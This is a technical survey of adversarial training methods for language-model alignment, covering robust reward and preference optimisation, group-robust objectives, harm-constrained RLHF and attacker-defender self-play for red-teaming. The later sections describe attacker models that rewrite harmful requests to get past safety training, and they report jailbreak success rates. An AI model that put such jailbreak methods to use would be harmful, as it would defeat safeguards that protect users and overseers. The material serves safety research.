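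A designer could also let the adversary alter the reward model's parameters. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the simple version doesn't help. Most reward models calculate a list of features $h(y)$ for each response and then take a weighted sum. If the adversary can move the weights by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, it lowers the policy's average reward by

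$$\epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[h(y)]\big\|.$$

This penalty depends only on the policy's average features, so it discourages responses whose features point in the same direction as that average, whether or not the reward model ranks them reliably. The objective also lacks the baseline that Liu, Lu and colleagues subtract, so the adversary can use up its budget on features that all responses share.

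Ono and colleagues instead let the adversary choose separate weights for each response. In their version of GRPO, training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. They calculate how far the weights would have to move to reverse this decision:

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{|r(y)-\bar r|}{\|h(y)-\bar h\|},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ are the group's average reward and features. They then multiply the response's effect on training by $1-\epsilon/\Delta(y)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response with $\Delta = 0.25$ keeps 60% of its effect, while one with $\Delta = 0.05$ has its effect reversed. The adversary's choices for different responses need not fit any single reward model, so this is a more pessimistic game than one with a shared adversary.

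They compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a separate gold model to score summaries against human-written ones. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 21% under ordinary training and 60% with the adversary. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adversary reached 66%, about the same as ordinary training at 67%, while a method that discourages unfamiliar responses reached 78%. The adversary helped most when the reward model had little training data. The policy still needed its own KL penalty, since with $\tau = 0.001$ the gold reward collapsed both with and without the adversary.

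## When the adversary reweights data, groups or constraints

An adversary that reweights can put more weight on some of the recorded comparisons, on one group of people or on a limit on harm, and the policy then has to do well under the new weights. This adversary is more limited than one that chooses the reward, which can go beyond what has been observed. When the adversary reweights comparisons or groups, the payoff is usually the negative of a training loss, so the adversary raises the loss and the policy lowers it.

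### Reweighting the comparisons

DPO minimises the average loss over the recorded comparisons, which assumes that future users will resemble the labellers. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the average with a worst case:

$$\min_\pi \max_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(z)].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of comparisons in the dataset, $\ell(z)$ is the DPO loss on comparison $z$, and $\delta$ is the radius of the ambiguity set. They study two choices of the distance $D$, the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance. Under the KL divergence, the adversary can form $P$ only by reweighting comparisons already in the data. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between comparisons. A Wasserstein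 adversary can also alter a comparison slightly, which extends the protection to similar prompts and responses that nobody labelled. The designer has to choose the cost that defines what counts as similar, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this cost may not match human judgement.

The KL adversary's best response has the same exponential form as in the general regularised game. With $n$ comparisons that start with equal weight, it gives comparison $i$ the weight

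$$p_i \propto \exp(\ell_i/\tau').$$

Xu and colleagues fix $\tau'$ directly instead of solving for the value that matches a given radius. Suppose three comparisons have DPO losses of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 because the policy agrees strongly with the first, is neutral on the second and disagrees strongly with the third. At $\tau' = 1$ their weights are 10%, 17% and 73%. At $\tau' = 0.1$ the third comparison has practically all the weight. Before training, the policy equals the reference and every loss is $\log 2$, so the adversary starts with equal weights and concentrates them as the policy learns some comparisons faster than others. For some models the researchers set $\tau' = 0.005$, so an extra loss of 0.05 multiplies a comparison's weight by about 22,000.

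A comparison can have a high loss because it records an unusual preference or because the labeller clicked the wrong answer. The formula raises the weight of both equally. Making training robust to a change in users can therefore make it more sensitive to label errors.

The Wasserstein version uses an approximation that adds to the DPO loss a penalty of $\delta$ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the comparison. This discourages policies whose loss changes sharply when a comparison changes slightly. The theory behind the approximation lets the radius shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the data grow. That suits sampling error, which also shrinks, but not a real difference between labellers and users, which remains however much data is collected.

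Robustness also makes learning slower, at least in theory. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, Xu and colleagues compare the parameters $\hat\theta$ learned from $n$ comparisons with the best robust parameters $\theta^*$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the Wasserstein version satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\alpha)}{\gamma^2\mu^2 n}},$$

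where $K$ bounds the loss, $\gamma$ measures its curvature, and $\mu$ measures how well the comparisons cover the features under every distribution in the ambiguity set. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. The KL version has the same rate. The researchers trace the slower rate to difficulties in analysing the robust loss, and leave open whether a better proof could improve it.

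In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, with a small weight on anger. DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training mix, but its score fell as the test preferences shifted towards anger, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on public benchmarks. The KL version with $\tau' = 0.01$ scored 0.75 on instruction following and 0.22 on hard mathematics, compared with 0.62 and 0.03 for DPO, though it fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on multistep reasoning.

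The DPO baseline in that second test looks weak. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trained the same Llama model with ordinary DPO on answers scored by the same reward model, and the trained model reached 0.75 on instruction following and 0.20 on mathematics. The two data pipelines differ, but much of the apparent gain from robustness may come from a poor DPO run. The experiment with fear and anger is better evidence, because it changes the preferences directly.

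### Doubting only the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that an adversary able to change whole comparisons can focus on prompts and responses that users will rarely see. They let their adversary change only the labels, arguing that developers control the prompts and responses and can collect more of them, whereas disagreement and inconsistency in people's judgements persist however much data developers collect.

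Let $q$ be the estimated probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The adversary may replace it with any $p$ for which

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \delta.$$

The left side is the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two label distributions. The loss is linear in $p$, so the adversary moves $p$ as far as the constraint allows against the policy's current preference. If the policy favours $y_1$, the worst-case $p$ is $q - \sqrt{\delta q(1-q)}$, or zero if that is negative. This closed form applies to each comparison, so it adds almost no computation to training.

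The DPO margin $m$ is the difference in implied reward between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly $m$, so the adversary adds a penalty of $\sqrt{\delta q(1-q)}\,|m|$, as long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the worst-case probability is 0.56, and the best margin drops from 0.85 to 0.22. With $q = 0.6$ and the same $\delta$, the adversary can push the probability to either side of one half, so the best margin is zero and the policy keeps the reference policy's relative preference between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

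This method needs an estimate of $q$, such as the share of several labellers who chose $y_1$ or a probability from an AI judge. If the dataset has a single yes-or-no label for each pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes and ordinary DPO remains. Kim and colleagues flipped preferences at random and found that the method handled the noise better than DPO and earlier robust versions. But they trained on the resulting probabilities, and random flips pull every probability towards one half. If 20% of labels flip, for example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. The training data therefore showed where the noise was. An error shared by all the labellers would instead leave $q$ near 0 or 1, so the method would treat the wrong label as reliable.

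Jian and Yang let the mix of groups, the prompts within each group, and the labels shift, each within its own radius. They limit the shift in the mix of groups by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move. For prompts, the adversary makes small changes to the prompt's numerical representation while the responses stay the same. For labels, the adversary may flip up to a fraction $\delta_S$ of them. When the margin is positive, this is equivalent to training on labels that are wrong with probability $\delta_S$. The best margin is then $\log\frac{1-\delta_S}{\delta_S}$, whereas the ordinary DPO objective with yes-or-no labels always improves as the margin grows. At $\delta_S = 0.05$, the best margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Unlike Kim and colleagues' penalty, this one works with a single label per pair. The bound on the parameter error shrinks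 as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so collecting more data from other groups doesn't improve it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give the adversary control of one weight for each group:

$$\min_\pi \max_w \sum_g w_g\, L_g(\pi), \qquad w_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g w_g = 1,$$

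where $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons. The adversary has no penalty, so its best response puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The training algorithm moves there gradually. At each step it draws a comparison, raises the weight of that comparison's group according to the loss, and updates the policy with the new weight. A correction for group size compensates for drawing small groups less often. On average, the weights change by

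$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} w_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose a majority group has 90% of the data, a minority has 10%, and both start with equal weight. If their losses are 0.4 and 0.9 and $\eta = 0.5$, the update multiplies their weights by 1.22 and 1.57. Rescaling gives weights of 0.44 and 0.56, so the minority accounts for 56% of the policy's next step, compared with 10% under ordinary DPO. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the minority's weight would reach 92%. Normally its loss falls as the policy adapts to it, and the weights stop moving once the losses are equal.

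The prompt includes the group's name, so the policy can respond to each group differently. The weights therefore don't change the ideal policy, as Ramesh and colleagues prove for their objective. Reweighting can help only when data or training is limited, or when the groups share parameters.

The researchers tested the method on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. The adversary raised the weights of the two countries for which the model initially performed worst. Loss and accuracy improved for the worst country, and the gap between countries narrowed. The researchers expect the method to help little when groups are similar in size and difficulty. They acknowledge that the objective may lower average performance, and they offer a parameter for balancing average and worst-case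 performance but leave open how to set it.

Jian and Yang's results suggest that the effect can be very small. They tested a version of their method with only the group adversary, which includes Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case. When the mix of groups changed, the worst group's accuracy for a Qwen model was 76.8% with this version and 76.2% with DPO. For a Llama model, it was 83.4% with either method. Changing the prompts alone raised the Qwen figure to 80.4%. Their groups were clusters of similar prompts and responses, so the policy could largely infer the group from the prompt, and the theory predicts little benefit in that case.

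Groups matter more when the policy can't tell who is asking, which is the case *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. In the paper's test with two simulated groups of equal size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

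The method first sorts users into groups without using group labels. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. Then, at every step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and runs a PPO update on that group's reward alone. The table shows win rates against the initial 7-billion-parameter model for three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 judging according to each group's preferences.

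| Training | Pair 1: A, B | Pair 2: A, B | Pair 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min over groups | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, A ten times larger | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison for group B, because the researchers trained the group reward models on data from equal numbers of users. Group B gains 8, 2 and 3 percentage points over that row, compared with 10 to 15 over the last row. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Group A lost nothing, probably because the two groups' preferences were compatible. In a smaller experiment, for example, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. When the majority's favourite response serves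 the minority badly, as in the earlier worked example, max-min training lowers the average.

Choosing the group with the lowest reward also requires rewards that are comparable across groups, but preference comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards fits the same comparisons, yet it may stop the algorithm from ever selecting that group. Subtracting each group's average reward under the reference policy would remove the arbitrary constant. Ramesh and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing losses instead, but the lowest achievable loss differs between groups. If members of a group agree with each other only 60% of the time, no policy can bring the group's average loss below 0.67, while a group with 90% agreement can reach 0.33. The adversary will keep raising the first group's weight even when its loss can't fall any further.

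*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead compares each group's result with the best that group could have had. This resembles regret, but it applies to every group, not only the worst-off. Groups may overlap, so one person can count as both young and an expert. The algorithm keeps a distribution over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' distributions. Each comparison a user makes updates the distributions for all of their groups.

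The experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion is the average rating a group would get from its best fixed mix of coffees divided by the rating it actually gets. A value of 1 matches that best mix, and higher is worse. Under the method, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that learned one mix for the whole population. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Training on the whole population raised average satisfaction but left the worst group worse off than serving all four equally often.

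### A harm limit as the opponent

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and a single reward model hides the trade-off between them. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model $r$ on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ on judgements of harm. The policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty, subject to a limit $d$ on the average cost. This constraint becomes an adversary when written as

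$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d\big).$$

The adversary chooses the multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily harm is penalized. If the policy exceeds the harm limit, the adversary can increase $\lambda$ without bound, so no such policy can be optimal. If the policy is below the limit, the adversary's best choice is $\lambda = 0$. At a saddle point, the policy is therefore either below the limit with $\lambda = 0$, or exactly at the limit with $\lambda$ large enough that exceeding it would not improve the policy's objective.

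For example, suppose a detailed answer has reward 1 and cost 1, a refusal has 0 for both, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\tau = 0.5$. With no limit on expected cost, the policy gives the detailed answer 88% of the time. With a limit of 0.3, the Lagrange multiplier at the saddle point is 1.42, and the policy gives that answer 30% of the time. Raising the limit by 0.01 would raise the best achievable objective by about 0.014, which is roughly the multiplier times the increase.

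This saddle point gives a different guarantee from the others. The policy is the best one that meets the stated limit, but it isn't protected against errors in the cost model, because the adversary chooses only the weight on the cost penalty. If the cost model rates a dangerous answer as harmless, increasing that weight will not discourage the answer.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the multipliers as an ambiguity set, which places constrained training in the same family as training against uncertain rewards. They prove that the two problems are equivalent if some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition) and the set of allowed multipliers includes an optimal one. The second condition can fail when a developer caps the multiplier to keep training stable. In the example, a cap of 1 would lead the policy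 to give the detailed answer half the time, above the limit of 0.3.

*Safe RLHF* alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the second update as

$$\log\lambda_{k+1} = \log\lambda_k + \eta\,\lambda_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[c]-d\big).$$

Like the group weights, the multiplier grows exponentially while its constraint is violated. *Safe RLHF* also divides the policy's training loss by $1+\lambda$ and splits the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost. The penalty's weight relative to the reward is then $(1+\lambda)\tau/2$, which doubles when $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 3. Penalizing harm more heavily therefore also pulls the policy closer to the reference policy.

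Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that their alternating method approaches a point where small changes no longer help the policy, though a better policy may exist. The theorem requires the payoff to be strongly curved in the adversary's variable. In constrained RLHF that variable is the multiplier, which enters linearly, so the theorem would need an added penalty on the multiplier to apply. They trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on a safety dataset to check convergence. The combined objective of helpfulness and harm improved as expected, but this does not by itself show that the model met the harm limit.

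*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its cost limit, and proposes a version that does. Even a model that meets the limit may be unsafe on some prompts, because the limit applies to the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that limiting the average relaxes the original aim of keeping every output's cost below a threshold. For example, a policy could meet a limit of 0.3 by refusing on 70% of prompts and giving the harmful answer on the rest. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than their average.

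### Choosing the radius, the groups and the limit

The adversary changes little if the radius is too small, but training concentrates on the least typical comparisons if it is too large. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows how quickly a poorly chosen radius can reduce accuracy. It trains a reward model from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at several total variation radii and measures average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses.

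| Radius | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% |

The best radius improves accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the noise of five training runs. Doubling that radius lowers accuracy by 12 points. A developer who is unsure of the right radius therefore risks much more by setting it too high than too low, at least on a test that resembles the training data. A larger radius might help under a large shift, but checking this requires preferences from the new population, which the developer could also train on.

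Similarly, an adversary can only protect the groups that the designer defines. In the survey experiment, Ramesh and colleagues used each country's most popular answer as the preferred response, so a model that serves every country well may still serve people with minority views in each country poorly. With Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering method, the designer doesn't have to name the groups but still has to choose how many to look for. In their tests on two simulated groups with clearly different preferences, the method sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

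Smaller groups are more specific but harder to learn about. Brodkey and colleagues' error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. With four possible answers, six groups and the coffee study's KL limit, it takes about two million comparisons in total to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed alternative beats the policy by more than 10 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. For a group of 1%, it takes about ten times as many. The method did well in the coffee study with about 3,000 comparisons, so the bound is very conservative.

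More data can't remove every error, because comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much they care. If a person who finds one answer perfect and another worthless picks the better one 98% of the time, even unlimited comparisons guarantee a group only about half the satisfaction of its best fixed mix. The guarantee rises to nearly all of that satisfaction if the members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it. Defining groups by what people want therefore works better than using demographic categories that only loosely predict it.

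Comparisons of which response is more harmful determine the cost only up to an additive constant, as with reward, so a harm limit of zero is meaningless until other evidence fixes the zero point. Labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe can do this. If the zero point is wrong, the multiplier will still converge, but the policy will satisfy a different limit from the one intended.

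## When the adversary writes the prompts

Reweighting recorded comparisons can only expose weaknesses that the dataset already contains. An adversary that writes its own prompts, here a second language model called the attacker, can find new ones. In red-teaming, people search by hand for harmful failures before a model is released. The game automates this search and repeats it as the policy changes.

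### The basic game

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, write the game as

$$\max_\pi\min_q\; J(\pi,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - b(x)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the attacker's distribution over prompts and $b(x)$ is a diversity bonus, which is higher for prompts unlike the earlier ones. The attacker minimises $J$, so subtracting the bonus rewards variety. In the safety experiments, $r$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to the response being safe. The bonus averages two measures of dissimilarity from earlier prompts, one based on shared word sequences and one on meaning.

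In round $t$, each player improves against the other's previous version:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_{t-1}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \tau_{\mathrm{step}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$q_t = \arg\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - b(x)\Big] + \tau'_{\mathrm{step}}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

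In practice the players take turns, with 200 training steps for the policy and then 400 for the attacker.

As the subscripts indicate, each player's reference moves every round, whereas the usual penalties keep it fixed. The penalty therefore limits the size of each step but not the total distance. Solving the policy's update exactly gives $\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau_{\mathrm{step}}}$. After $T$ rounds the policy is the ordinary RLHF solution with KL weight $\tau_{\mathrm{step}}/T$, so a long run removes almost all of the protection that a fixed KL penalty gives against errors in the reward model.

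For their theorem, Zheng and colleagues start both players from uniform distributions, assume that every update is exact, and return the average of each player's policies over all rounds. If both step weights grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the duality gap of the average pair shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$. The constants in the proof give

$$\mathrm{Gap} \le R\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}}\,\Big(\sqrt{\log|\mathcal X|} + \sqrt{\log|\mathcal Y|}\Big),$$

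where payoffs lie between $-R$ and $R$, and $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses. With 200-token prompts and responses, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $R = 1$, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 1.7 million rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no bonus, the gap can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound says nothing until about 17,000 rounds.

The algorithm that the researchers ran starts from a model already trained on example answers and returns the policies from the last round instead of the averages over all rounds. In many games, the last policies can keep cycling while their averages converge. Here, if the updates are exact, the last policy for answering prompts does at least as well on every prompt as the average, because the reward for each response to a given prompt never changes and every round moves probability towards better responses.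 Exact updates are hard to achieve, because a neural network can't adjust its answer to each prompt independently. The theorem also treats the bonus as a fixed function of the prompt, but in practice it depends on the prompts generated so far.

### Why the attacker needs a diversity bonus

Without the bonus, the attacker's payoff is linear in $q$, and its best response is to write the prompt with the lowest expected reward every time. Suppose the current policy earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on three prompts. The attacker puts all its weight on the third, even though the policy does almost as badly on the second.

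The step penalty only delays this collapse. If the policy stays fixed, the attacker starts from equal weights and $\tau'_{\mathrm{step}} = 1$, the third prompt has 73% of the weight after 10 rounds and over 99.99% after 100. To prevent the collapse, Zheng and colleagues analyse a version that rewards the attacker for entropy, with payoff

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \tau' H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x).$$

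The attacker's best response then gives each prompt a weight proportional to $e^{-V(x)/\tau'}$, where $V(x)$ is the policy's expected reward on that prompt. At $\tau' = 0.1$, the three weights are 0.5%, 27% and 73%, and they stay at these values however long training lasts. The gap shrinks at the same rate as before, provided every prompt the attacker uses has at least some minimum probability.

Up to a constant, the entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution over prompts, so it weakens the guarantee for any single prompt by $\tau'\log|\mathcal X|$. For 50-token prompts from the same vocabulary, $\log|\mathcal X|$ is about 519. Even $\tau' = 0.01$ then weakens the guarantee by more than 5, and the reward can't exceed 1. The bonus makes training cover more prompts, but the saddle-point inequality no longer guarantees the policy's performance on the worst of them.

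In the experiments, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the bonus had a larger effect than the game itself. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe response, as judged by the classifier Llama-Guard.

| Training | Anthropic red-teaming set | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 30.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 10.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 |
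| Game without diversity bonus | 9.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 |
| Game with diversity bonus | 4.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 |

The test sets contain 2,000, 700 and 360 prompts, so the differences between the second and third rows are close to sampling error. The last row is clearly better. The bonus also produced better attackers, but only when the opponent was learning too. Against other models, on prompts derived from the Anthropic set, the bonus raised the success rate of the game's attacker from 45% to 49%. For an attacker trained against a fixed model, it lowered the rate from 38% to 34%. The researchers suggest that the fixed model was too easy to beat for the attacker to learn prompts that were both varied and effective.

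A policy that refused every request would get a perfect score in the table. Zheng and colleagues left helpfulness to future work, and later designs include it in the game.

### When the attacker changes the best policy

The policy conditions on the prompt, so its best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often that prompt occurs. This is why $q$ does not appear in the formula for $\pi_t$.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to prove that its game, AdvGame, has a unique equilibrium. The attacker receives a harmful or benign seed request and rewrites it as a prompt with the same intent. The policy, called the defender, answers the rewritten prompt. Each player maximises its own reward minus a KL penalty towards its own reference model, with weight 0.1 in the experiments.

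For the defender, each prompt is a separate RLHF problem with one solution, so the same defender is best against every attacker. Against that defender, the attacker also faces an ordinary RLHF problem with one solution. A developer who could solve these problems exactly would not need an attacker, because training on any distribution that includes every prompt would give the same defender.

The argument assumes that the defender knows which seed the prompt came from, but Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the real defender has to infer this from the prompt. That matters if the attacker can make a harmful and a benign request look the same. Let $h$ be the fraction of the time that an ambiguous prompt comes from a harmful seed. Answering earns 1 if the request is benign and 0 if it is harmful, and refusing earns the reverse. If the reference model answers half the time and $\tau = 0.1$,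 the best defender answers 98% of the time at $h = 0.3$ and 2% of the time at $h = 0.7$. The attacker controls $h$, so in this case the attacker does change the defender's best policy, as in any game with a hidden condition.

Even when every prompt is unambiguous, the attacker affects what a real model learns. If a type of prompt makes up 0.1% of the training distribution, 10,000 samples contain about 10 of them. If the attacker raises the share to 10%, they contain about 1,000. The ideal answer is the same, but the model trains on far more examples of it, and some of that learning transfers to similar prompts through shared parameters.

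Paulus and colleagues measured this effect by removing parts of their method one at a time. In the full method, a judge model compares responses in pairs, and the training prompts and responses come from a model whose weights are a moving average of recent models' weights. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on three collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

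| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changed it on HarmBench. The judge and the moving average both mattered more, so a developer who copied only the game would lose most of the benefit.

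### A zero-sum game with a safety theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both roles. Its method, Self-RedTeam, prompts the model first to act as the attacker and rewrite a seed request, then to act as the defender and answer the rewritten request. The attacker wins if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a benign request. Without the benign requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

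Their theorem concerns a simplified game in which an unsafe response earns the defender $-1$, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and refusing is always safe. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would limit the defender to $-1$, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

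This proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. A language model samples its responses, and for a defender that does this, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If safe, helpful answers earn 1, a defender could answer a prompt unsafely half the time and still average 0. Equilibrium rules this out only on prompts that the attacker actually sends, where the defender would gain by replacing the unsafe answers with refusals. The guarantee also depends on the reward model recognising unsafe responses. A model that refuses everything would satisfy the guarantee without any training.

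The real training rewards include extra terms, for following the output format and for preserving the seed's intent, which are not zero-sum. Liu, Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret these terms as constraints on which policies each player may use:

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal C_A}\;\max_{\pi\in\mathcal C_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

The set $\mathcal C_A$ contains attackers that follow the format and can still write benign prompts, and $\mathcal C_D$ contains defenders that follow the format and don't refuse benign requests. The payoff is again zero-sum, and the extra reward terms act as soft penalties for breaking the constraints. As their weight grows, the penalised game approaches the constrained one.

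The researchers state that the theorem carries over unchanged, but the proof needs a small repair. It relies on a defender that refuses every request, and $\mathcal C_D$ excludes such a defender. A defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers benign ones could replace it, if it can tell the two apart. When the attacker can make them look the same, such a defender may not exist, and the proof fails.

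Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 seed requests, half of them benign, and a KL weight of 0.01. They added ordinary training on example answers to preserve conversational quality. The fairest baseline is the same training on a fixed set of prompts. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training on fixed prompts cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 74% to 51%, and self-play cut it to 37%. On HarmBench, attack success fell from 13% to 8% and 6%, respectively. On DAN, both methods cut it from 22% to about 10%.

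The Qwen models remained mostly as helpful as before. The 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 36.9% to 38.1%, and its compliance with benign prompts that look like jailbreaks fell from 99% to 97%. The standard Llama 3.1 model's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Its compliance with those benign prompts was 94% when each player could reason privately before writing and 53% otherwise.

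### Payoffs that are not opposite

Paulus and colleagues argue that attack and defence are not truly zero-sum. They want the defender to deflect harmful requests by steering the user towards safe, related information. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can succeed by making the defender produce nonsense. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. The scores below show the difference for a harmful request.

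| Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gets the same reward for eliciting nonsense as for eliciting a harmful answer, and nonsense is easier to elicit. Paulus and colleagues expect such an attacker to settle for nonsense, leaving the defender untested against real attacks. They also use separate models for the attacker and defender, because they think a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to cannot be a safe defender.

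Without the zero-sum form, the defender's payoff at equilibrium is no longer a guaranteed minimum against every attacker, because an attacker with a different aim may not do as much damage as it could. This doesn't matter in the idealised AdvGame, where the best defender is already optimal on every prompt. But when prompts are ambiguous or parameters are shared, the defender has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, and the guarantee would be useful.

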